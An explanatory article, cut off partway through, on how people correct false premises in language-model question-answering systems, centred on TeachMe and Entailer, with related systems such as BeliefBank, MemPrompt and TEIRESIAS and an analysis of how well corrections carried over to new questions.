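# Human correction of false premises in a language model's reasoning

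## What does it mean to correct a premise that a language model reasons from?

Some question-answering systems built on language models show each answer with the statements they derived it from. A person can mark one of those statements as false, or add a true one that was missing, and have the system try the question again. Some of these systems also store what the person wrote and look it up when a related question arrives. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes the clearest example, TeachMe, built at the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers have since applied the idea to the free-form reasoning that newer models write before answering, and to agents with long-term memory. The method is relevant to AI safety as a form of oversight because it lets a person check more than the final answer, which matters most when the model has more information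 about the subject than the person does.

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes the program that produces TeachMe's explanations and illustrates its use with a hypothetical conversation about magnets. The user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. The system answers that it can, because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper is not magnetic. On its second attempt, the system answers that a magnet cannot attract a penny, because a penny is made of copper and copper is not magnetic.

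If the user had only replied "wrong", that would settle this case, because the question has two possible answers. With four options, three would remain. Even with two, the reply wouldn't identify the false premise. A system could reach the right answer by keeping its premise about copper and changing its premise about what pennies are made of, and it would still be wrong about copper pans and copper wire. "Copper is not magnetic" rules out that repair. It also applies to objects the user never mentioned. In a similar dialogue that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues give, a user's correction about a penny later supports the right answer about a copper pan. Whether a given model uses the information in a correction is an empirical question.

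### Premises, beliefs and proofs

A premise here is a statement from which the model derives its answer. A correction is a person's statement that a premise is false, or a true statement that the person supplies to replace it or to fill a gap. An entailment proof is a set of premises in plain language from which a reader would normally infer the answer. Tafjord and colleagues warn that these proofs lack the guarantees of formal deduction. They borrow a loose standard, under which an inference is valid if "a person would typically infer" it.

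Both of the 2022 papers define a model's belief as a statement to which the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true, and both note that other definitions are possible. This definition is easy to satisfy. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) tested a question-answering model on thousands of simple statements about animals and plants. The model affirmed about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true. The false ones it affirmed included "A poodle is a bathroom." A model can also affirm two statements that contradict each other. A stricter definition would require the model to affirm a statement's paraphrases and implications too.

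A proof is called truthful if the model believes its premises, whether or not they are true, and faithful if the choice of answer depends on the proof. This use of "truthful" differs from ordinary English, as an example from Entailer's test questions shows. The program answered that plants in a desert grow closer together. Its premises were that a desert contains little water, and that plants grow closer together to conserve water as the supply decreases. The second premise is false, but the model believed it, so the proof was truthful. The proof was also faithful, because its score decided which answer the program gave.

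A proof that shows what the model actually believes, including a false premise, is useful to a person looking for the model's mistakes. If the program had displayed a plausible premise that the model did not believe, the user would have found nothing to correct, and the mistaken belief about desert plants would have stayed hidden.

### How Entailer builds a proof

Entailer uses a single language model, with 11 billion parameters, to write premises that might entail a given hypothesis and to score them. The model gives one score between 0 and 1 for whether a statement is true, and another for whether a hypothesis follows from a set of premises, regardless of whether those premises are true. Both scores come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the output words "true" and "false".

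The researchers trained the model on 1,313 school-science questions, each with a worked proof of its correct answer. A model trained only on good proofs will write a proof of anything, true or false. The paper gives the example of a proof that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. So the researchers had an early version of the model write proofs for the wrong answers to the same questions. Crowdworkers then judged whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. This gave about 7,000 labelled premises and 3,400 labelled inference steps for the two scoring tasks. After training, the researchers kept the model frozen for new questions.

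When a multiple-choice question arrives, a separate model first turns each option into a plain assertion. "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow" becomes two hypotheses, "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". For each hypothesis the program then samples several sets of premises, six in its most accurate configuration. It puts every premise back to the model as a true-or-false question and has the model score the inference step. It throws out any set in which a premise or the step scores below 0.5. The score of a surviving one-step proof is a product:

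proof score of H = d(p₁) × d(p₂) × … × d(pₙ) × e(P ⊢ H)

Here H is the hypothesis, P is the set of premises p₁ to pₙ, d is the model's direct score for the truth of a single statement, and e(P ⊢ H) is its score for the step from the premises to the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "A paperclip is made of metal" can be proved from the premises "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". Tafjord and colleagues report a score of 0.995 for the first premise and 0.998 for the step. If the second premise scored 0.99 (an invented figure), the proof would score 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998, or about 0.983. The program scores proofs for every candidate answer this way and returns the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

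Because the score is a product, a single doubtful premise gives the whole proof a low score, and adding premises can never raise it. Five premises at 0.95 each give about 0.77 even if the step is perfect. Multiplying also treats the scores as independent probabilities, which they may not be. The product is best used to rank proofs.

The program can also try to prove the premises themselves. Each statement in the growing tree then has a direct score, which the researchers compare to a fast guess, and the score of the best proof the program has found for it. The program keeps the higher score and passes it up the tree. Suppose the model had given "Steel is a metal" a direct score of only 0.80, so that the paperclip proof scored about 0.79. If the program found two premises for "Steel is a metal" that scored 0.97 and 0.98, with a step at 0.99, their product of 0.94 would replace the 0.80 and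 raise the score of the whole proof to about 0.93. If the new premises scored 0.85 and 0.90, the product would be only 0.76, so the program would discard them and leave "Steel is a metal" as an end point of the tree.

That comparison is the main stopping rule. The other is a limit on depth, which was three levels in the experiments. As an exception, the program always gives the top hypothesis at least one step of proof, so that every answer comes with reasons. The search is slow. On the researchers' hardware, a four-option question took about 80 seconds with one-step proofs and about 360 seconds with proofs of up to three levels.

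The stopping rule affects what a user sees. Earlier programs of this type worked backwards from a conclusion until they reached facts that someone had supplied. Entailer works backwards until it reaches statements that the model already scores higher than any support it can find for them, whether or not they are true. If the model were sure that copper is magnetic, a branch of the search would end at that sentence, and the user would see the mistaken belief stated explicitly.

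Proofs help most when the model is unsure of a conclusion but sure of the premises. Entailer was uncertain whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but it gave high scores to the premises that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. A proof adds little for a plain fact, such as Jupiter being the largest planet in the solar system. Over whole test sets, answering by proof gave users a proof to inspect and left accuracy about the same as answering by direct score. On OBQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, Entailer answered 75.2% correctly with either method. On QuaRTz, a set of 557 questions about qualitative relationships, it answered 75.4% correctly by proof and 74.1% by direct score, a difference too small to be significant.

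Six annotators from the institute compared one-step Entailer proofs with explanations by Macaw, an earlier question-answering system, for 100 questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. All 100 answers were correct, so we learn little from the comparison about proofs of wrong answers, which a person making corrections would need to read.

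The researchers also tried letting the program return whichever answer had the highest confidence, whether from its direct score or its proof. In that variant, the program chose an answer other than the one with the best proof for 16.8% of the OBQA questions and 14.2% of the QuaRTz questions. The premises shown for those questions might all have been beliefs of the model, and so truthful, but they had not decided the answer. In the standard version, every proof is faithful by construction because the program chooses answers only by their proofs. "Faithful" here describes only how the program picks among candidates, not how the network arrives at the scores.

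### From a wrong answer to a faulty premise

A user can trace a false answer to its source because a false conclusion cannot follow validly from true premises. If the system did derive the answer from the premises it gave, then at least one premise is false or the step from them is invalid. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues state this as the principle behind TeachMe's user interface. A user who objects to the answer about the penny therefore has three things to check: what pennies are made of, whether copper is magnetic, and whether the conclusion follows.

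Sometimes the error is in the inference rather than in a premise. Entailer once concluded that new leaves begin to grow during fall, based on the premises that old leaves begin to fall during fall and that new leaves begin to grow. Both premises are reasonable, but they don't establish that new leaves grow in the fall. Changing a belief would be the wrong fix, and TeachMe lets the user block the inference.

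The user needs to know, or have good reason to think, that the answer is wrong. In TeachMe's design, the user is a teacher who asks questions they already know the answers to. A right answer is no evidence that every premise behind it is true, because an incorrect argument may reach a correct solution by accident, as Lacave and Díez note in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*. A person who opens the proof only when the answer is wrong will therefore miss some false premises.

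Tafjord and colleagues explicitly make another exception for faulty questions. Some test questions had more than one defensible answer, or depended on an ambiguity such as whether "animal" includes humans. The official answer key could then mark an answer wrong even though the premises and the reasoning step were correct.

Under the loose standard of entailment, a user can accept every premise and every step and still be left with a false conclusion. Entailer concluded that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a kind of fruit. Most readers would accept both premises, and many would accept the step, since people make such inferences all the time. The conclusion is false because a strawberry carries its seeds on the outside. A logician would call the step invalid, because "often" allows exceptions, and by that strict standard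 the principle still holds. But the researchers did not train the model to that standard, and an ordinary user would not judge by it. The natural correction in this case is to add a new statement that strawberries are an exception.

### Earlier systems

The idea of fixing a program by correcting what it reasons from is much older than language models. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1977) presented TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a human expert correct the rules of MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics by chaining if-then rules. Davis (1979) printed a complete TEIRESIAS session in a later article with the same title.

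MYCIN had attributed a patient's infection to two bacteria. The expert objected that one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, should not be on the list and that two others were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. The expert accepted the rule but said its first condition, that the organism's category was unknown, should have failed because the program should have been able to determine that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then showed the rules that could have established this but had not applied. The expert judged those rules correct too, so a rule had to be missing. The expert typed one in, and TEIRESIAS ran the case again, this time without the three errors. With the category known, the rule for *Pseudomonas* no longer applied, and another rule that required the category produced the two missing bacteria.

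Davis partly staged the case by deleting a rule beforehand to create the fault, so the session demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often experts succeed with it. He argued that experts struggle to answer a question like "What should I know about the patient?" because they have never put much of what they know into words. They find it easier to look at a particular mistake, with the facts of the case and the program's reasoning in view, and say what knowledge would have prevented it. TEIRESIAS also had a last resort for experts who were sure that the result was wrong but could find no error in the reasoning. Davis meant it for faults in the part of the program that applied the rules, which he otherwise assumed to be sound.

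MYCIN stored its knowledge as a list of rules, so a rule added by an expert applied to every later case that met its conditions. A language model has no such list and writes its premises afresh for each question. Entailer's designers proposed adding corrections as text to the model's input, which encourages the model to use the corrected statements but cannot guarantee that it will.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues count TEIRESIAS and Convince, a system that Kim and Pearl published in 1987, among early attempts to have users debug a program's knowledge, and they judge that these attempts had limited success. An earlier paper by Kim and Pearl dealt with networks of causes and effects, in which each variable has a degree of belief, and gave a method that updates all the beliefs in a single pass through the network. A person who changes the belief about one variable in such a network also changes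 the beliefs about everything connected to it, without writing a rule. Arrangements in which people inspect a system's explanations and correct the errors they find are now called explanatory interactive machine learning, a name that comes from Teso and Kersting (2019).

In BeliefBank, the 2021 system, a program did most of the correcting. Kassner and colleagues stored a model's yes-or-no answers as a list of beliefs, each weighted by the model's confidence. They added some 2,600 constraints, such as "every dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". A constraint solver then looked for the set of true and false labels that broke the fewest and weakest constraints while departing as little as possible from the model's answers. For example, the model had affirmed both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other beliefs,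 such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver labeled "vertebrate" false. The solver alone raised the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed truths and false alarms, from about 69 to about 86. But it also introduced errors. Since rats have tails and catch mice, several weak constraints together outweighed the correct belief that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed it.

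Kassner and colleagues also briefly tested a human corrector. After the first tenth of the questions, a person went through the stored beliefs and corrected all the bad ones, about six on average. The solver then continued as before. Final accuracy and consistency were each two points higher, beyond the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves, which suggests that the few corrections also improved beliefs the person hadn't changed. The researchers call the result preliminary. The corrector worked from a list of the model's past answers, and BeliefBank could not explain how the model had reached them. TeachMe, by contrast, stores statements that users supply after reading a proof.

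## How does a teachable system take in a correction and use it again?

TeachMe keeps its users' corrections in a list of English sentences, which Dalvi Mishra and colleagues call its memory. A correction changes only this list, because the weights of the language model that writes and scores the proofs are fixed after training. When a later question arrives, the program searches the list for sentences that look relevant and gives them to the model with the question.

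The main alternative to storing corrections is model editing, in which a program adjusts the weights so that the model answers a given question differently. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), whose paper *MemPrompt* describes a related system, objected that such edits had so far caused uncontrollable changes outside their intended scope. A stored correction can affect only the questions for which the search retrieves it. Anyone can also read the list of corrections and delete an entry that turns out to be wrong. However, a correction has no effect unless the search finds it and the model uses it.

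### What the user can do

TeachMe displays its answer with a one-step proof and prompts the user to indicate whether they agree with both. The user can expand any premise to see how the program would support it, and can open the proofs it attempted for the answers it rejected. These proofs help when the program rejected the right answer because the model classified a true premise as false, since the displayed proof is for a different answer and may not mention that premise.

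A user who disagrees can respond in several ways, and TeachMe handles them differently.

| What the user does | What TeachMe records | What happens on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a premise as false | The negation of the premise, in memory | The model receives the negation with the question |
| Edits a premise or supplies a missing one | The user's sentence, in memory | The program can make a proof start with that sentence |
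| Affirms a true statement that the model disbelieves | The statement, in memory | The model receives the statement with the question |
| Chooses a fact when the system finds no answer | The chosen fact, in memory | The program tries to build a proof on it |
| Blocks an inference | The inference, on a separate list | The program may not use that inference |
| Calls a fact irrelevant | Not specified in the paper | Not specified in the paper |

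Blocking suits errors like the one in the earlier proof about new leaves growing in the fall. But each entry on the blocked list covers only an inference from particular premises to a particular conclusion, so it probably helps little with later questions. Blocking the inference about leaves would not stop the model from making the same kind of mistake about feathers.

After each change, TeachMe tries the question again. Once the user agrees, it also stores the premises, the answer and the proof so that it will respond consistently if the same points come up later. Its memory therefore holds both sentences that users wrote and sentences that they only approved. A user who clicks "Yes" because the answer is right also approves the premises.

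### How a stored sentence gets into a new proof

The program searches its memory with BM25, a standard ranking formula that *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) describes in detail. BM25 scores a stored sentence higher for each word it shares with the question, and shared words count for more if few other stored sentences contain them. It ignores word order and meaning, so "pennies" in a stored sentence does not match "one-cent coins" in a question.

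TeachMe adds up to five of the best matches to the model's input as context, alongside the question. To prepare the model for this, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues trained it on contexts that mixed three grades of sentence, from best to worst: premises from the correct proof, other facts associated with the question, and loose matches from about 1.5 million sentences of science text from Wikipedia. Labels in the input marked each sentence's grade, but the researchers deliberately mislabelled some sentences. This training should make the model rely heavily on sentences labelled as relevant, while also giving it some practice at ignoring a bad one.

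Training used such contexts for all three of the model's tasks: writing premises, scoring single statements and scoring the step from premises to conclusion. A retrieved sentence can therefore change both what the model writes and how it scores what it has written.

Context alone might not be enough, because the model could write its usual premises without using the new sentence. So TeachMe also uses forced generation, in which the program makes a retrieved sentence the first premise of a proof and has the model continue from there. The program does this with each retrieved sentence in turn. The first premise affects the rest of the proof because a language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what precedes it.

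The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The program searches memory using the words of the question and its answer options, and keeps up to five sentences.
2. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis, as Entailer does.
3. For each hypothesis, the model writes a proof that starts with the first retrieved sentence, another that starts with the second, and so on. It then writes one more proof with no fixed opening.
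4. The model scores the premises and the step in every proof, and the program discards any proof that fails these checks.
5. The program returns the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

With five retrieved sentences and four answer options, this gives 24 ways to begin a proof, six for each option. Many of them don't produce a useful proof. If the search returns a sentence about birds for a question about sand, the model still has to continue from it, and the checks in step 4 should then reject the result. The proof with no fixed opening matters most when every retrieved sentence is irrelevant.

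Forced generation guarantees that the program will try a stored sentence as a premise. It gives no guarantee that the resulting proof will win.

### The penny and the copper pan

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues show a session in which a user teaches the system about magnets and pennies in two corrections. When asked whether a magnet can attract a penny, the system answers that it can, because a magnet can attract magnetic metals and, it assumes, a penny is made of magnetic metal.

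The second premise is false, so the user supplies the missing fact, "A penny is made of copper." Marking the premise false would store something like "A penny is not made of magnetic metal", which would settle the question about the penny but not help with other copper objects. The program tries again with the user's sentence as the first premise. It still answers that a magnet can attract a penny, now because a penny is made of copper and a magnet can attract copper.

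The new proof uses the first correction, which has also exposed a second mistaken belief that the first proof did not show. The user marks "A magnet can attract copper" as false, and TeachMe stores "A magnet cannot attract copper." On the third attempt the system gives the right answer, and the user accepts it.

Some invented scores show how the second correction could reverse the answer. Suppose the model scores "A penny is made of copper" at 0.9 and the final step of either proof at 0.95, and that these scores stay fixed. The middle number in each product below is the score for "A magnet can attract copper" or for its denial.

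| Conclusion | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| A magnet can attract a penny | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.26 |
| A magnet cannot attract a penny | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.34 | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.73 |

The stored sentence lowers the score of the false premise from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises the score of the true one from 0.4 to 0.85. The scores for a statement and its denial need not add up to 1, because the model scores each separately. The table is also simplified, because Entailer discards any proof with a premise that scores below 0.5. It would have discarded the "cannot" proof before the correction and the "can" proof after it, but the answers would be the same.

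The effect of a correction depends on the scoring formula. An earlier version of the TeachMe paper describes a system that averages the premise scores before multiplying by the score for the step, whereas Entailer multiplies all the scores. The researchers found that averaging worked better in their system, probably because it makes a single unreliable score less damaging. But it also reduces the effect of correcting a single premise. With the invented numbers, averaging would give the right answer 0.83 and the wrong one 0.57 after the correction, a lead of 0.26, compared with 0.47 for multiplying.

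Now suppose someone asks whether a magnet can attract a copper pan. No user has mentioned pans, but "A magnet cannot attract copper" shares three informative words with the question, so BM25 should rank it highly. The program uses it as the first premise of a proof that a magnet cannot attract the pan. The model only has to add that a copper pan is made of copper, which it very likely scores as true. The search may also return the sentence about what pennies are made of, because it contains "copper", but that sentence doesn't help prove anything about a pan.

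The pan is an easy case for the search. If the question were whether a fridge ornament will stick to a copper pot, the only important word it shared with the correction would be "copper". In a memory with dozens of sentences about copper wire, copper ore and copper roofs, the correction about magnets might not be among the top five results. The model would then answer without it, even though it was still stored.

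### Why a correction may leave the answer unchanged

A correction only biases the model, even when the search retrieves it. It enters as text, and the model recomputes its scores with that text included. If the stored sentence had moved the scores less, say to 0.6 for "A magnet can attract copper" and 0.55 for its denial, the wrong answer would still have scored higher, by 0.51 to 0.47.

The TeachMe paper is inconsistent about how strongly facts in memory affect the model. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues write in one passage that these facts override the model's confidence in a premise, and in another that training encourages the model to use them but does not force it to. One of their test questions supports the weaker description. The question was what a plant needs to benefit from a rain storm, and the right answer was xylem, the tissue that carries water up from the roots. To simulate a user's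 correction, the researchers had put a sentence stating this in the memory. The search found the sentence and the model built a valid proof on it, but the model then scored the sentence at 0.045, close to certainly false. The system chose "dirt" instead, on the grounds that clouds produce rain and plants require dirt to grow.

A wrong answer can also have more than one proof. In the penny session, the user's first correction removed the premise about magnetic metal, and the model reached the same conclusion with a proof about copper. Another possible proof is that pennies are metal and magnets attract metal, which doesn't mention copper. To block that proof, a correction about copper would have to lower the score of a premise about metals in general. The model might connect the two, but the control algorithm doesn't ensure that it will.

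The same mechanism lets a sentence affect unrelated questions. One user taught the system that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. With that sentence in memory, the system could answer a question about how some birds find locations, for which it had earlier chosen "eggs". But the system also retrieved the sentence for a question about which animal uses gills to breathe. Without memory, it had correctly chosen salmon, though a bad proof for penguins scored almost as high. Having the irrelevant sentence in the context shifted the scores slightly, which was enough to make the system choose penguins instead.

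A stricter design could give every stored sentence a score of 1, which would have saved the proof about xylem. But it would not automatically lower the score of a contrary premise worded differently, and it would force the system to accept a user's mistakes wherever they applied. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues concede that the effects of adding knowledge to the input are not fully predictable, even after careful training.

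### Correcting the request or the output

Two related systems, from overlapping groups of researchers at the Allen Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, also pair a frozen model with a memory of what users have said, but they store corrections to something other than the model's premises.

MemPrompt stores users' clarifications of what they meant. In the paper's example, a user asks GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a word similar to "good". GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood", and the user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", MemPrompt finds the earlier question and attaches its clarification to the new one. GPT-3 then answers "amazed".

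Taking in a correction depends on GPT-3 stating how it has read the question. Madaan and colleagues prompt it to do this with a few worked examples that pair each answer with a short restatement of the task. Other examples also include a clarification, which the restatement repeats, so that GPT-3 will follow clarifications. The memory stores each clarification under the question that GPT-3 misread. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the program adds the stored clarification to the prompt.

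The user doesn't need to know the answer to make this kind of correction. Someone who can't think of a synonym for "surprised" can still see that GPT-3 is treating the request as one for a homophone. A TeachMe user has to know something about copper and can be wrong about it, whereas people are rarely wrong about what they meant by a phrase. But a correction about meaning may hold only for the person who made it. Another user might say "similar to" and want a word that sounds alike, and Madaan and colleagues say their single-user design leaves open the problem of conflicting entries from different users.

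When a simulated user corrected GPT-3, the share of word-relation questions it understood rose from 37% to 98%, and it almost always answered correctly when it understood the question. This was less true when GPT-3 judged whether an action was acceptable and the simulated user corrected its choice of moral category. GPT-3 could recognise that a question was about harm and still give the wrong judgement. Accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and the correlation between a correct category and a correct judgement was only 0.36.

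The moral questions also include similar cases that a search by word overlap would miss. Filling in a false time sheet at work and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party are both cases of lying to authority, but they share hardly any words. For a harder version of the task with free-text clarifications, the researchers trained a second model to guess what clarification a new case would need. The program then searched the memory for the stored clarification closest to the guess, which TeachMe does not do. This gave 45.2% accuracy, compared to 38.5% for a search that compared sentences by learned measures of meaning.

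*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes FBNet, which applies corrections after the model has finished. A frozen model writes a plan for an everyday goal. In its plan for a trip to see an alligator, driving to the zoo and getting in the car could happen in either order. The user comments, "Get in a car before driving." A separate model, the corrector, turns the comment into a specific edit, such as moving, adding or deleting a step, which the program applies to the plan. FBNet stores the comment in memory under the faulty plan. If a later plan is similar enough to a stored one, the corrector receives the old comment and tries to repair the new plan with it.

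The corrector has to learn this skill from examples. The researchers collected 1,542 cases of a faulty plan, a comment and a repair, and used 843 of them for training. The corrector produced exactly the reference edit 38% of the time when it received a comment written for the plan at hand, compared to 3.5% without a comment and 3% with a comment meant for an unrelated plan. Exact matching understates its success, because many of its other edits were good repairs in different words. A harder test used 72 plans that the researchers made by altering earlier ones, for example by changing a bus to a train. With comments from memory, the corrector matched the reference edit for 16.7% of these plans, compared to 6.9% without comments.

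The model that writes the plans never receives the comments, so it will keep producing plans in which people drive before they get in the car, and the system has to use the memory to fix the mistake each time. A repaired plan also doesn't show the user whether the planning model would now accept the correction about cars. In TeachMe, the user can check whether the new proof includes the corrected statement among its premises.

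## How far did TeachMe's corrections carry over to new questions?

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues used the penny and copper pan example to explain their design. To measure whether stored corrections improve answers to later, different questions, they taught TeachMe on one set of questions and tested it on another. A program served as the teacher in the main experiment, and eight people did in a smaller one.

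### The simulated teacher

The questions came from OBQA and QuaRTz, and the results depend on how people wrote them. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, 2018) built OBQA from 1,326 elementary science facts. They showed a crowdworker one fact, such as "metals conduct electricity". The worker thought of an everyday fact to combine with it, such as "a suit of armor is made of metal", and wrote a four-option question that required both facts. This produced 5,957 questions, about 4.5 per fact.

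*QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) has a similar structure. It starts from 400 statements about how one quantity affects another, such as "More rain causes damper surfaces." Crowdworkers wrote two-option questions about these statements, and other workers then altered each question so that its answer switched. A question about how more rain affects the land is therefore paired with a nearly identical question about less rain.

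Dalvi Mishra and colleagues call the statement behind a question its core fact. Their simulated teacher went through 4,957 OBQA questions and 1,348 QuaRTz questions, and stepped in only when TeachMe answered wrongly. It then added the question's core fact to the memory without examining the proof, on the assumption that the system either lacked the fact or had failed to use it. The researchers then tested TeachMe, with no further teaching, on 500 other OBQA questions and 557 other QuaRTz questions.

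| Setup | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, without proofs | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| TeachMe before teaching | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| TeachMe after feedback on its wrong answers | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| TeachMe after feedback on every teaching question | About 1 point higher at most | About 1 point higher at most |

Teaching raised TeachMe's score by 4.4 points on OBQA (22 questions) and 2.3 points on QuaRTz (13 questions). TeachMe did slightly worse than direct answering before teaching, and 1.8 points better on both sets afterward. The direct answerer was never given the stored facts, so we can't tell how much of that lead came from the proofs and how much from the facts. People answer about 92% of OBQA questions correctly, and about 95% of QuaRTz questions when given the relevant statement.

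The researchers describe the last row of the table as only an approximate upper bound, because adding facts can also lower accuracy. When they tested the system on OBQA after increasing amounts of teaching, accuracy rose overall but dipped as the share of teaching questions grew from 20% to 30%. They attribute such dips to distracting facts that the search retrieved from the larger memory.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues stress in their abstract that TeachMe needed feedback on only 25% of the teaching questions to come within a point of the upper bound, though the body of the paper gives the share as about 30%. Much of this efficiency probably comes from questions sharing facts. The 4,957 OBQA teaching questions draw on at most 1,326 facts, so each fact has nearly four teaching questions on average, and a wrong answer to any of them puts the fact in memory. If TeachMe failed 27% of the questions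 and its failures were evenly spread, the memory would hold roughly two-thirds of the facts. The 25% also leaves out the work of finding the wrong answers, since a human teacher would have to know the answer to every question to pick out the ones that needed feedback.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report that 74 of the 500 OBQA test answers changed from wrong to right after teaching. They don't report how many changed from right to wrong, but the net gain was only 22, so about 52 must have. The other entries in this table follow from the published accuracies in the same way.

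| | Right after teaching | Wrong after teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before teaching | 311 | 52 | 363 |
| Wrong before teaching | 74 | 63 | 137 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

After being taught, TeachMe correctly answered more than half of the questions it had previously gotten wrong, but it missed about one in seven of those it had previously gotten right. Nearly half of its errors after teaching were on questions it had answered correctly before.

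The paper gives no significance test. If a changed answer were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 74 to 52 would occur about 6% of the time, so the OBQA gain is suggestive, but one test set of this size can't establish it firmly. The evidence from QuaRTz is weaker. If answers there changed as often as they did on OBQA, about 140 would have changed, and a net gain of 13 could easily be due to chance.

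An irrelevant sentence caused the earlier error about gills, and such sentences probably account for many of the 52 losses. They will also fix some answers by chance, but they should break more than they fix because TeachMe started with 363 right answers and 137 wrong ones. The relevant facts therefore probably helped by more than the net gain, and a system that retrieved fewer irrelevant sentences might keep more of that benefit.

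A different problem makes the gain look too large. TeachMe starts an extra proof from each retrieved sentence, so the taught system had up to six times as many chances to find a high-scoring proof. Tafjord and colleagues had found that, without any feedback, Entailer did slightly better when it chose the best of six sampled proofs than when it used the first one. The taught system beat Entailer's best scores on the same questions by only 1.8 points (nine questions) on OBQA and half a point (three questions) on QuaRTz.

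This comparison is rough because Entailer's best configuration also allowed deeper proofs (though depth made no significant difference in those tests) and the two systems may have scored their proofs differently. Still, it suggests that a good part of TeachMe's gain, and perhaps most of it on QuaRTz, could have come from trying more proofs. The researchers could have checked this by giving the untaught system six proofs per option or by filling the memory with unrelated facts, but they report neither control.

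### Why answers improved and why errors remained

An answer can also become right for a bad reason. The researchers examined a random sample of 50 of the 74 OBQA answers that had changed from wrong to right, and sorted them by what the new proof contained:

- In 14 cases (28%), the proof used the question's core fact. TeachMe concluded that owls are likely to hunt at 2 a.m. because nocturnal predators hunt during the night and owls are nocturnal predators.
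- In another 14 (28%), it used a different but relevant stored fact. The core fact for a question about wax was that wax is an electrical insulator. The search missed it, but TeachMe still matched wax with rubber because both are thermal insulators.
- In 10 (20%), it used a remotely related fact. To show that a decaying log leaves the earth richer, the proof began with "The mantle is a layer of the Earth."
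- In 12 (24%), it used a spurious fact and made no sense. TeachMe concluded that dunes can be made of the same thing as castles, partly because some birds live in forests.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues count the first three groups as good reasoning, for a success rate of about three-quarters. Including the third group seems generous, because the fact about the mantle contributes nothing to the conclusion about the log. That conclusion rests on a later premise that anything that decays will leave the earth richer. On a stricter count, 28 of the 50 improved answers, or 56%, used a stored fact that was relevant to the question. If the sample is representative, that comes to about 41 of the 74.

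The incoherent proofs ranked first because the model gave high scores to steps that didn't follow. The researchers suggest this happened because its training data had too few examples with two unrelated premises. The dunes proof was also weak because its last premise just restated the answer.

They also examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after teaching. In 27 of them (54%), the memory contained the core fact but the search didn't return it. In 12 (24%), the memory didn't contain the fact. For example, nobody had stored "Sunlight produces heat," and TeachMe said that an ice cube placed in sunlight will grow because a glacier is made of ice and a plant requires sunlight to grow. In 6 (12%), the search found the core fact but the model failed to build a good proof for the right answer. In the remaining 5 (10%), the model built a good proof but scored a wrong answer higher, as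 in the earlier example about xylem.

The search was therefore the largest single cause of failure. The researchers tested it separately on OBQA's development questions, which they used for neither teaching nor the final test. The memory held the core facts of the teaching questions. The right core fact came first in the results 31% of the time and was among the top five 51% of the time. Returning ten sentences instead of five raised this only to 58.8%, and the extra sentences could have distracted the model. Indexing each fact by the words of the question that had prompted it, which resembles how MemPrompt stores its clarifications, lowered the top-five figure to 36.6%.

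Matching by words failed on a test question that asked whether a toad, a snake, a turtle or a skunk is warm-blooded. The memory contained "A mammal is warm-blooded", but no option used the word "mammal". The search ranked at least five other sentences higher, and TeachMe wrongly chose the toad. These recall figures somewhat understate how often the search was useful, because a different fact can sometimes help instead, as in the question about wax.

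Earlier work on the same datasets gives an idea of how much a model might gain from better retrieval. In 2019, Tafjord and colleagues trained a model that scored 68.8% on QuaRTz without any background statements, 73.7% with a statement found by search, and 79.8% with the right one. Imperfect search therefore lost more than half of the possible gain.

On OBQA, Mihaylov and colleagues found that giving a 2018 model the right core fact raised its accuracy by only about five points, to roughly 56%. Adding the question writer's everyday fact raised it to about 77%. Most of these questions require both facts, but in a sample of 100 training questions, 21 could be answered without the core fact. One asked what clouds look like on a rainy day, and knowing that clouds produce rain doesn't help to choose "gray". TeachMe's underlying model was much better than the 2018 one at supplying everyday facts,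 so these numbers don't predict its performance, but they do suggest that perfect retrieval would still leave some errors.

### Eight human teachers

The simulated teacher always had a suitable true fact to offer. To see whether people could find useful facts for themselves, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues selected 31 OBQA questions based on five core facts that TeachMe struggled with. It had answered 20 of the 31 wrongly. The researchers put one failed question for each core fact in a teaching set and kept the other 26 questions for testing.

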